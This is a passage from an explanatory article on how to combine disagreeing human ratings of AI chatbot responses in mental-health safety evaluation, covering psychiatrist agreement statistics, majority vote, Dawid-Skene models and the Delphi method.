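| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
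| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Agreement was poor on every factor, and worse where mistakes would be most dangerous. The average deviation between raters was 0.60 of a point for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Raters disagreed about as much on responses to users with hallucinations as on those about suicide. The difference between suicide and ADHD is modest, at 0.14 of a point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

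Psychiatrist C gave the lowest average scores on five factors but the highest scores on both harm factors. Jafari and colleagues take the high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger, but in their published rubric a 5 on severity means "No foreseeable harm". By the rubric, C thought the responses were safe but had too little warmth and too few disclaimers, so a single adjustment for strictness would not bring C's scores into line with the other raters'.

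On boundaries, which covers how clearly the AI states its limits and advises professional help, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, or 92 percent, so A's opinion of a response made little difference to C's score. Jafari and colleagues instead read the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. They point out that C gave a 2 to 96 percent of the responses that A had given a 4, but that is only slightly above C's overall rate.

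A constant gap between raters' scores can push alpha below zero by itself, and that seems to explain much of the negative alpha here. The ICC for the same ratings is slightly above zero, which suggests that the psychiatrists tended weakly toward the same ranking. A rough calculation from the three averages, together with the ICC and alpha, gives a consistency ICC of about 0.3, assuming that alpha used squared differences. That is still poor, but it points more to weak agreement between raters who scored at very different levels than to outright opposition.

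### Clarifying the rubric and rating again

The boundaries scale combined disclaimers and overstepping in one score. A response earned a 2 for "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 for clearly stating the AI's role and recommending professional care when warranted. A response that gives no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. Rater C told the interviewers that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The two raters applied different standards, but the rubric also allowed both readings.

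A clearer rubric would have one item for whether the response says it comes from an AI and another for whether it diagnoses the user or prescribes treatment. The psychiatrists would then independently rate new responses on the reworded factor and on a few factors whose wording hadn't changed. If agreement rose only on the reworded factor, the old wording probably caused the disagreement, but if it rose on every factor, practice might explain the rise. The PsyGUARD students discussed their disputes, but the psychiatrists should not do so before rating, because discussion could also raise agreement.

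Missing facts should be handled the same way. In the example of the distressed man, the developer could tell the five raters which country he lives in. Two of them strongly preferred the reply with the crisis number. If they change their minds when they learn that the number won't work there, their disagreement with the others was about a fact.

Clarifying the rubric can also settle a dispute over standards without anyone noticing. If the new rubric requires every response to mention that it comes from an AI, A can apply the rule and still think it unnecessary. Agreement will rise because the developer has decided the question. That is fine if the developer meant to, but A's objection will no longer appear in the ratings.

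### Asking for reasons

Interviews come last partly because people can find a reason for almost any score, including one they wouldn't give again. Each rater should explain their scores privately, before hearing anyone else's explanation. "I missed the question about self-harm" suggests a slip, "I assumed he was in the United States" suggests missing information, and "Any reply to a message like this must give a number" suggests the rater was applying a standard.

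Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the rating was finished, and describe three clinical outlooks:

- Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking whether a response could hurt someone. Responses that avoided active harm generally passed, even if they offered little therapeutic help.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. For B, a safe response could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again.
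- Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances. An AI cannot know how isolated a user is or what care they can reach, so C wanted it to be explicit about its limits.

A stated reason is more convincing if it predicts the scores. C's reason does, because C noticed that few responses contained the reminder and gave nearly all the responses low scores. A researcher could test it further by searching the 360 responses for such reminders and checking whether C scored those higher. The other two psychiatrists' reasons are harder to confirm. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.05 for C's, so B may have been recording one general impression under both headings. With only one psychiatrist per outlook, nobody can separate the effect of the outlook from that person's scoring habits.

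The disagreement probably isn't limited to these three people. *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. Nina Vasan, one of the researchers, calls the disagreement "structural". But a poll doesn't collect reasons, and an ambiguous question can also produce an even split.

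### The case against adjudication

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could have resolved the disagreement. They point out that the psychiatrists had already calibrated for 90 minutes, and argue that longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgment. That danger is real, but it applies mainly to open discussion, and some consensus methods use anonymous ratings to reduce it. The researchers also give no figure for agreement before the calibration session, so readers can't tell how much it helped. The psychiatrists practised on other examples and had no second round in which to revisit the disputed responses, so the study did not try adjudication.

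The researchers also argue that the disagreement came from clinical outlooks, so adjudication would require someone to abandon a philosophy. This is most persuasive for boundaries, where C had a clear rule and seems to have stuck to it. The evidence is weaker elsewhere because each psychiatrist rated each response only once, and the researchers acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how consistent each psychiatrist was. Some apparent differences in outlook could be scores that the same psychiatrist would have changed a week later. Agreement on correctness was as low as agreement on empathy, even though a panel could check at least some disputed claims against clinical guidelines. Psychiatrists could also accept a label without changing their philosophy, just as a clinician can follow a hospital protocol that they would have written differently.

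Finally, Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication assumes discussion can reveal a correct answer. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is a good reason not to call an adjudicated label the truth, but a weaker reason not to adjudicate, because a developer still has to decide how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user. As Jafari and colleagues say themselves, a developer who averages the scores is making that decision too. They would prefer raters to declare their outlook before rating, so that developers can keep ratings from different outlooks separate.

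The study is good evidence that well-trained clinicians can still disagree strongly after a short calibration. It cannot show how much of the disagreement would have remained with a better rubric and a second round.

### When clinicians agree

Another group of clinicians agreed much more closely on a similar subject. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) evaluated VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations as a human standard for comparison, with three clinicians rating each one. Their alpha was 0.77, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

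That figure pools five criteria, so the closest equivalent in the psychiatrists' study is the pooled alpha of 0.147, not the −0.203 for boundaries. The VERA-MH form creates some agreement automatically, because it marks the other four criteria as not relevant when a clinician finds no sign of suicide risk in a conversation. But this explains little of the difference between the studies, because alpha stayed between 0.76 and 0.81 when the researchers adjusted for this and for the severity of disagreements.

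Jafari and colleagues asked raters to judge the degree of qualities such as warmth, while the VERA-MH clinicians answered 30 items about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. The VERA-MH rubric had also settled the issue that divided psychiatrists A and C, by classing a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. The clinicians only had to say whether the chatbot had given the reminder, so they could agree on that even if they disagreed about whether it should have.

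However, the rubric would not help clinicians decide which reply to the distressed man was better. If they judged him to be at risk, they would have to class both failures (giving no crisis contact and not asking about suicidal thoughts) as having high potential for harm.

A detailed checklist has its own weakness, since one item can decide the whole rating for a criterion. When two VERA-MH clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" (27.5 percent of disagreements). In those cases, the two clinicians might have differed on little more than one behaviour.

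The studies also used different kinds of raters. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical backgrounds. The VERA-MH clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received training and then feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues, who also work for the company, warn that a shared workplace may have inflated agreement.

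VERA-MH settled the question of AI reminders in advance, which suggests that the task explains a good part of the gap between 0.147 and 0.77. It is impossible to say how much, because the questions, the scales and the raters all differed. Giving the VERA-MH form to the three psychiatrists, and the eight five-point scales to the Spring Health clinicians, would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the raters.

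## Majority vote and models that infer a hidden true label

Researchers often do not report how they turned ratings into labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded how researchers had resolved disagreement in the 2,667 rating tasks they audited.

| Way of resolving disagreement | Share of all tasks | Share of tasks with a stated method |
|---|---|---|
| None stated, scores averaged, or one rater per item | 76.1% | – |
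| Majority vote | 12.6% | 52.7% |
| Discussion until raters agree | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| Other or mixed | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Decision by an expert | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Decision by a third rater | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Disagreement kept as a spread of labels | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Votes weighted by reliability or expertise | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The share of tasks that used discussion rose from 3.0 percent in 2018–2021 to 5.5 percent in 2022–2025. The category covers any conversation that ends in an agreed label, so it doesn't show how many researchers used a consensus method with fixed steps. The shares are also approximate, because the language model that carried out the audit matched the human answer key on this question for 80 percent of tasks, about as often as two humans matched each other.

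*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reports similar results from an earlier manual count of papers that introduced text datasets. Among the papers in which raters assigned labels, 34 percent reported majority voting, 14 percent had a skilled person settle the labels, and 46 percent did not explain their method clearly. Only two papers used Dawid-Skene, the best-known latent-label model, although statisticians have studied such models for decades.

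### When majority vote works

Suppose three raters each label 70 percent of items correctly and make mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78 percent of the time. With five raters the figure is 84 percent, and with nine it is 90 percent.

When each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. If each rater is right 40 percent of the time, as might happen with a subtle harm that most people miss, the majority vote is right 35 percent of the time with three raters and 27 percent with nine.

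The calculation also depends heavily on the raters making mistakes independently. Suppose all the raters mislabel the same one item in five, perhaps because it contains slang that none of them know, and each is right 87.5 percent of the time on the other items. Each rater's average accuracy is still 70 percent, but the majority is now right 77 percent of the time with three raters and 80 percent with nine. Adding more raters cannot raise it above 80 percent.

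Real raters do seem to share mistakes. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a dataset in which ten people per item judged whether one statement follows from another. The raters' average accuracy was 84 percent. If ten raters that accurate made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 99 percent of the time, but the actual majority vote was right 89 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the average counts every rater equally, however many items they labelled. But even if only 75 percent of the answers had been right, a majority vote would have been right about 95 percent of the time if mistakes were independent.

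### When no answer is correct

This arithmetic applies only when the question has a correct answer. If both replies to the distressed man are defensible, "right 70 percent of the time" has no meaning, and a three-to-two vote only measures the preferences of five people. Suppose 60 percent of all the developer's raters would prefer response A. About 32 percent of random five-rater groups would still label B as better. Hiring more raters would measure their preferences more precisely, but a majority for A still wouldn't make A correct.

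A vote for a single winner can also discard responses that most raters accept. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each one as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three participants, so a developer who kept only the most accepted response would have discarded at least one other that most of them accepted.

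One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a pragmatic reply about corporate life. Two of them also accepted a reply that explained the tension between national language and office practice, but this second reply would be discarded under a single-winner rule. Across the study, the third response in each set won on only 14 prompts but had two-thirds support on 73. Some of that gap comes from ties, because on 44 prompts no response was the sole favourite and the winner was chosen by an arbitrary rule.

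Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 percent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the 79 percent observed. The 79 percent therefore mostly reflects how readily people accepted responses, and it does not support Chua and colleagues' argument that the discarded responses expressed distinct cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that argument, although the published examples are only illustrations.

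Still, the study identifies a problem with the question developers usually ask. Majority voting did not cause the loss by itself, because a separate majority vote on whether each response was acceptable would have kept every response that two participants accepted.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for weighting raters by their accuracy when the right answers are unknown. They assumed that each item has one hidden true label and each rater has a fixed table of error rates. For the labels "harmful" and "safe", the table gives the chance that the rater says "harmful" when the item is harmful and when it is safe. They also assumed that raters' errors are independent given the true label.

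The table captures a rater's bias as well as skill. For example, a cautious rater might label 95 percent of harmful items and 50 percent of safe ones "harmful". A "harmful" label from this rater nearly doubles the odds that the item is harmful, while a "safe" label cuts those odds to a tenth.

The calculation alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for both. The first step takes the error rates as known and works out how likely each label is for each item:

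P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k) × θ_2(k) × …

π_k is the share of all items whose true label is k, and θ_1(k) is the chance that rater 1 would give the answer they gave if the true label were k. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

The second step treats those probabilities as known and re-estimates the error rates. Suppose the probabilities of harm for all the items rater 2 labelled add up to 50, so about 50 of them are harmful. If the items rater 2 called harmful contribute 30 of those 50, the new estimate of how often rater 2 labels harmful items correctly is 30/50, or 60 percent. The shares π_k are the averages of the item probabilities. The program usually starts from the majority vote and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

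Suppose the program's final estimates are that rater 1 labels 90 percent of harmful items and 10 percent of safe ones "harmful", while raters 2 and 3 each do so for 60 percent of harmful items and 40 percent of safe ones. Harmful and safe items are equally common. On one item, only rater 1 says "harmful".

| Answer | Chance if the item is harmful | Chance if the item is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: "harmful" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
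| Rater 2: "safe" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rater 3: "safe" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three together | 0.144 | 0.036 |

The probability that the item is harmful is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, so the model's label is "harmful", despite the majority vote. Six raters like 2 and 3 would all have to answer "safe" to outweigh rater 1. The result also depends on how common harmful items are. If only one item in ten were harmful, the same three answers would give a probability of 0.31, and the label would be "safe".

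If someone has measured the error rates against known answers, this calculation is the best possible way to combine votes. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) explains that Dawid-Skene approximates it using estimated error rates.

### Where the error rates come from

With no answer key, the only evidence about a rater's accuracy is how often the rater agrees with the others. In the example, rater 1 is right 90 percent of the time and the other two are right 60 percent of the time. Rater 1 will agree with each of them on 58 percent of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while raters 2 and 3 will agree with each other on 52 percent. When the two labels are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both, every pair of raters satisfies

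2 × agreement − 1 = (2a_1 − 1) × (2a_2 − 1)

where a_1 and a_2 are the accuracies of the two raters. The left side is 0.16 for the pairs that include rater 1 and 0.04 for the other pair. It follows that (2a_1 − 1)² for rater 1 is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives an accuracy of 0.9.

The model relies on a gap of six percentage points between two agreement rates, which could easily be chance in a sample of 100 items. It therefore suits a project with thousands of ratings much better than an expert panel with a few dozen items.

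The equation has a second solution, because the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Rater 1 would then be right only 10 percent of the time and the other two 40 percent. Both solutions fit the votes equally well, because reversing every true label and every accuracy leaves the agreement rates unchanged. Wullschleger and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in related models and handle it by starting from the majority vote. So although these models can overrule the majority on particular items, they still rely on it being right more often than not.

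### When a minority has its own standard

Suppose three raters always prefer the reply that asks directly about self-harm, and two always prefer the reply that gives a crisis number. On 60 percent of the pairs, one reply does better on both counts and all five raters agree. On the other 40 percent, they split three to two. The two raters therefore disagree with the majority vote on 40 percent of the pairs, and the model will treat them as error-prone.

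This can make the labels far too confident. Suppose the other three raters slip occasionally, so their estimated accuracy is 95 percent, while that of the two dissenters is 60 percent. A three-to-two split then gives odds of 19³ × (0.4/0.6)², or about 3,000 to 1, in favour of the majority's choice. Only three of the five raters preferred that reply, yet the model assigns a probability above 99.9 percent that it is better. The model treats the three votes as independent evidence, although they come from one rule applied three times.

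One of the main attractions of these models is that they give a measure of certainty for every label. The blog post *Annotation, disagreement, and consensus* mentions this advantage when summarising work by Rebecca Passonneau and Bob Carpenter, who also reported collecting crowd ratings at less than half the cost of the conventional approach. However, the measure of certainty can be badly misleading for disputed safety judgments.

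Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied Dawid-Skene to two versions of DICES, a dataset in which large groups rated conversations as safe or unsafe. The smaller version had more than 100 raters per conversation. Kohli sampled between 3 and 20 raters per conversation, ran the model on their ratings and compared its output with the full group's split. The model was more than 99 percent certain of its label for 92 percent of conversations in one version and 98 percent in the other. With ten raters per conversation in the smaller version, plain vote shares were about seven times closer to the full group's split than the model's output was.

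The estimated error tables help explain this. On items that the model classed as unsafe, raters said "unsafe" about 80 percent of the time. On items that it classed as safe, they said "safe" only 50 to 61 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Kohli concludes that the model treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence. Many of the "safe" items also seem to be simply the ones that divided the raters.

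Kohli acknowledges that the comparison takes the full group's split as its target, so it penalises Dawid-Skene for inferring a single true label, as it was designed to do. This would not trouble someone who believes that each conversation is either safe or unsafe, but that belief is hard to defend when 50 out of 100 people consider a conversation unsafe.

A developer can at least check whether the low-scoring raters agree with each other. Two raters who are independently right 60 percent of the time should agree on about 52 percent of items, but the two who always look for a crisis number agree on all of them. This suggests a shared standard or copying, and the developer should ask for their reasons before giving their labels less weight.

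### Hard items and comparisons

Dawid-Skene assumes that a rater is as likely to slip on an obvious threat as on an ambiguous joke with the same true label. GLAD, a model from 2009, adds a difficulty for each item:

P(rater is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88 percent of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 55 percent of the time when easiness is 0.1. As items get harder, every rater's accuracy approaches 50 percent.

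The models that Wullschleger and colleagues tested come from the theory of exams. The simplest replaces the product with ability minus difficulty. A rater with an ability of 1 facing a difficulty of 3 is right only 12 percent of the time, which is much worse than guessing. This allows the model to represent trick questions, but without an answer key, the only sign of a trick question is that the raters with the best records disagree with the rest. The researchers' estimates of rater ability were nearly the same with and without the answer key on most datasets, but their estimates of item difficulty were less reliable.

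Models that also estimate item difficulty may penalize minority raters less, since they can attribute a split vote partly to the item's difficulty and not only to rater error. But such a model would classify the reply to the distressed man as a hard item, even though raters on both sides may have found it easy to judge.

For comparisons, researchers can add a reliability for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula. In one version, known as Crowd-BT, rater m prefers A with probability

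η_m × P(A > B) + (1 − η_m) × P(B > A)

where η_m is the rater's reliability. At η_m = 1 this is the ordinary formula. At 0.5 the rater's votes carry no information, and below 0.5 a vote for B counts as evidence for A. That makes sense for someone who has misread the instructions and is picking the worse reply. A rater who sincerely holds the opposite standard would get the same treatment, and their votes would strengthen the side they voted against.

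Training a reward model on every vote, without modelling rater reliability, still requires choosing a rule for combining the votes. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) argue in *Differential Voting* that the loss used to train a reward model is itself a voting rule. They equate the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the Borda count, in which a response earns a point each time a rater places it above another.

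The choice of rule can change the winner. For example, suppose a third response, C, gives the distressed man only a crisis number. Three raters rank the replies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A wins by majority vote, beating each of the others three to two. But B wins under the Borda count, with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. The choice of loss function can decide between A and B in this way, though few developers would think of it as making that decision.

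### Tests against majority vote

Dawid-Skene does best in simulations. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it with simulated raters, some of them adversarial, and it labelled six to seven percentage points more items correctly than majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points without the adversarial raters, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when the raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, a lopsided error that an error table can capture. These results are close to a best case because simulated raters vote independently, as the model assumes.

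With human raters, the gains are smaller. Wullschleger and colleagues compared majority vote, Dawid-Skene, GLAD and their exam-theory models on six datasets with known answers. The exam-theory models came first on four of the six, but only by narrow margins. Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of animals that look alike, where raters often confuse particular pairs of species. When the researchers trained classifiers on the ratings, no method was significantly better than majority vote on both accuracy and calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches its success rate.

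AI raters are a harder test for these methods, because models with similar training may well make similar mistakes. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), Dawid-Skene scored 0.500 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, while majority vote scored 0.624. Dawid-Skene also scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, with 0.551 against 0.650 for majority vote. The two methods were about equal on the other two benchmarks. A new method that corrects for dependence between the AI agents reached at least 0.713 on MMLU without an answer key, which suggests that shared errors caused much of Dawid-Skene's shortfall there. The new method did not beat majority vote on TruthfulQA.

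Newer weighting rules also have a mixed record. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) used eight language models as raters on three datasets, one of them preference data, and the rules it proposed nearly always performed best. But one of those rules, OW-I, did significantly worse than majority vote on TruthfulQA in the 2026 test.

Dawid-Skene is probably worth trying when a developer has human raters of uneven quality, thousands of items and a question with a right answer. It takes little extra work once the ratings exist, and the items where its label differs from the majority's are useful for someone to check. Majority vote is the safer default with AI raters, or with a question about standards, if only because readers can see how it produced each label.

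All these comparisons need an answer key, which sometimes comes from discussion. Govindarajan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice*, had crowd workers mark which sentences in online replies gave advice. On 203 sentences from a forum for parents, agreement with the expert key (kappa) was 0.669 for Dawid-Skene and 0.620 for majority vote, a difference of roughly four sentences. On 110 sentences from a general advice forum, the figures were 0.681 and 0.680. Before the experts resolved their disagreements to produce the key, their agreement with each other was lower than any of these, with kappas of 0.529 and 0.572.

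## The Delphi method: anonymous ratings in repeated rounds

When experts settle an answer key by discussion, the most forceful speaker may decide it. The Delphi method lets experts revise their judgments without meeting. Researchers developed it during the Cold War at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (Shang, 2023) describes how the researchers asked several military experts about the probability and intensity of a Soviet attack, then repeated the exercise with anonymous feedback. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the method's aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

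### How a Delphi runs

1. The organiser chooses the panellists. Shang recommends between 8 and 23 people with varied expertise. In a panel of ten, each person already supplies a tenth of the answers.
2. Each panellist privately rates every item and gives reasons.
3. The organiser returns a summary without names. It usually gives the median and some measure of spread, alongside the panellist's own score, and it may include the reasons.
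4. The panellists rate the items again, and can keep or change their scores.
5. The organiser applies a stopping rule chosen before the first round, such as a fixed number of rounds, a required level of agreement, or too little change to justify going on.

Delphi procedures vary. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of responses had to defend or reconsider it. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), panellists scored recommendations for measuring privacy and needed three rounds to meet the stopping rule. Nobody dropped out, but the study took from February to November 2024. Shang estimates that an ordinary two-round Delphi takes two to six months. That is far too slow for the thousands of comparisons in a training set, so a developer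 would have to reserve the method for a small number of disputed items.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explains how the procedure is meant to avoid three common problems of committees. First, the most talkative person can dominate, though they may know no more than anyone else. Anonymity prevents this and also makes it easier for people to change their minds. Second, much of what people say in meetings serves their own interests or the group's rather than answering the question, so the organiser passes on only scores and relevant reasons. Third, people give in to group pressure. The organiser therefore calculates the result from everyone's final scores, usually as a median, so nobody has to agree and a wide spread may remain.

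Unlike a single private vote, repeated rounds let a panellist who misread a response or overlooked a risk reconsider their rating after seeing that others scored the response differently.

### Two ways to converge

In a hypothetical case, a user who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks a chatbot what to take for a sore back. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen for a few days, with food. Five mental health professionals score the statement "This is an acceptable reply" from 1 to 9. Four find the reply clear and friendly, but the fifth knows that ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood, sometimes to a toxic level.

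| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2, after reading the reasons | Round 2, after seeing only the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Median | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In one version, the organiser circulates the fifth panellist's note about lithium, and the others look it up and lower their scores. In the other, the panellists see only the median score of 7, and the fifth decides she must have been too cautious.

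Both panels end with the same spread of ratings but reach opposite conclusions. The first result deserves more trust because anyone can check the reason for it in a drug reference. A false claim could have moved the ratings just as far, so the organiser should check factual claims before circulating them. The second panel learned nothing about the reply. A majority vote after the first round would have labelled it acceptable too, and the second round removed the only sign that something was wrong.

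### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experimental evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups did better than averages of independent judgments in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They did not consistently beat other structured methods, so some of the benefit may come from having any orderly procedure. These counts don't show how large the improvements were.

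In Dalkey's 1968 experiments at RAND, the panellists were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. They estimated almanac figures they were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds they saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers. Across 220 questions, the second-round median was closer to the truth than the first on 89, further away on 51 and unchanged on 80. The median therefore improved in 64 percent of the cases where it changed.

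Two groups answered a second time without feedback, one after a day and the other after half an hour, and neither became more accurate overall. The first group's median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, while the second group's improved on four and got worse on seven. Both groups then received the usual feedback before a third round. The feedback helped the second group, whose median improved on nine questions and got worse on five, but the first group's median again improved on as many questions as it got worse on.

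Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original idea, especially in how much the panellists know and what feedback they get. They think a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better than the experiments suggest. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions.

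*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reviewed a real Delphi forecast from 1969 and found it over-optimistic. Many of the contributors had become disillusioned with the project.

### Why the estimates improved

Dalkey called panellists who kept their first estimate "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". The holdouts' first estimates tended to be more accurate. In his explanation, swingers therefore tend to bring the average closer to the truth when they move toward the group.

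Suppose the true answer is 100. Three holdouts estimate 90, 100 and 120, and two swingers estimate 300 and 500. The mean is 222. If the swingers come down to 150 and 200 after seeing the feedback, the mean falls to 132, but the median stays at 120. As Dalkey points out, the median can move only if somebody crosses it, so simple convergence cannot explain why the medians improved.

He concluded that people's estimates were pulled strongly toward the median and much more weakly toward the true answer. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their estimates more. He could not say why, but suspected that feedback prompted them to use knowledge they had left out of their first estimate.

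Panellists changed their answers mainly because they were far from the median, whether or not they were right. This does harm in cases like that of the fifth panellist in the lithium example. Dalkey also found that the spread of answers shrank much more than the error did. Close agreement was a fairly good sign of accuracy in the first round, but a weaker one after feedback. A developer who wants to use agreement as a measure of certainty should therefore take it from the first round.

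Confidence ratings may also help. The group's median was closer to the truth on questions where the group as a whole felt confident, although selecting the most confident students did not produce a more accurate group. A panel could rate its confidence in each item with little extra effort.

The panel in the lithium example got the right answer because it exchanged reasons, but Dalkey found no benefit from sharing reasons. He asked students whose answers lay outside the middle half to explain their answers, and circulated summaries before the next round. The group that received the summaries did not improve more than a control group that saw only numbers. The experiment had just 20 questions, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

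The experiment was also a poor test of what an expert panel could gain from exchanging reasons. The students had no access to outside information, so their reasons were mostly further guesses. Dalkey warned that the result might not hold for "hard information", which he did not feed back in any of his experiments. A pharmacist's note about a drug interaction is hard information, while a note that a reply "feels cold" is closer to what the students exchanged.

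### From estimates to preferences

All of this evidence concerns questions with a correct answer. Some questions about AI responses have one, such as whether a reply like B discourages distressed people from seeking help.

Which reply is better also depends on how much weight a panellist gives to warmth and to speed. Dalkey admitted that he had no experiments on value judgments, but proposed three signs that a panel might be estimating something real. First, the scores should not be spread evenly or bunched at both ends of the scale. Second, panellists should converge after feedback. Third, two similar panels should reach similar judgments and move in the same direction between rounds.

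The panel that scored reply B 1, 1, 5, 9 and 9 would fail the first test. Convergence is weak evidence, since people may converge to fit in. Comparing two panels is more useful because it would at least show whether the label depended on who was invited. But two panels of clinicians trained in the same tradition could agree on a convention that other clinicians reject.

Dalkey also mentions some evidence that people who are only expressing how they feel converge very little after feedback. That would ease worries about conformity, but it would also mean that extra rounds do little to settle items that ask about feelings.

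### Sackman's attack and the replies

Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique that RAND itself published, recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it. His most serious charge was that its consensus is "specious" because panellists who have seen the median have in effect seen the "correct" answer, so their later scores are no longer independent. He argued that by the third or fourth round, even stubborn dissenters tend to yield to spare everyone another round.

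He compared Delphi to an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif reported in 1936. People in a completely dark room looked at a fixed point of light, which seemed to drift because they had nothing to compare it with. Their estimates of this illusory movement differed widely when they judged alone, but converged within three sessions when they heard one another's estimates.

Sherif's experiment shows how a panel can converge even when there is nothing real to estimate. It does not explain Dalkey's results, because group suggestion alone should move medians away from the truth about as often as toward it. Rowe and Wright's count, 25 years later, is further evidence against the claim that Delphi produces only conformity. But both findings depend on questions with known answers. Sackman's objection still applies when a panel converges on which of two replies is kinder, because nobody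 can check whether the panel has moved toward a correct answer.

Sackman also criticised the comparisons that seemed to favour Delphi. In one early experiment, Delphi groups of graduate students had forecast 13 of 16 economic indicators more accurately than the other groups. Sackman objected that the other groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, whether or not they had finished. The researcher had also not checked whether extending past trends would have done as well.

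Sackman's remaining complaints concern vague questions and hurried answers. He timed himself as a panellist in one study, answering 207 questions in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds each, and called the results snap judgments. Linstone and Turoff (1975) are more lenient in *The Delphi Method*, a collection of studies. They define Delphi broadly as a way of structuring group communication and call it "more of an art than a science", and their checklist of pitfalls includes sloppy execution and overselling. On that view, a hurried questionnaire is a badly run Delphi and doesn't discredit the method.

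Vagueness should be less of a problem with AI feedback, because panellists judge a specific text rather than a one-sentence description of the future. Haste could easily be a bigger problem, since a single response may take several minutes to read properly. Sackman quotes a recommended limit of 25 items per questionnaire, which seems about right for long responses.

### When a panel counts as agreed

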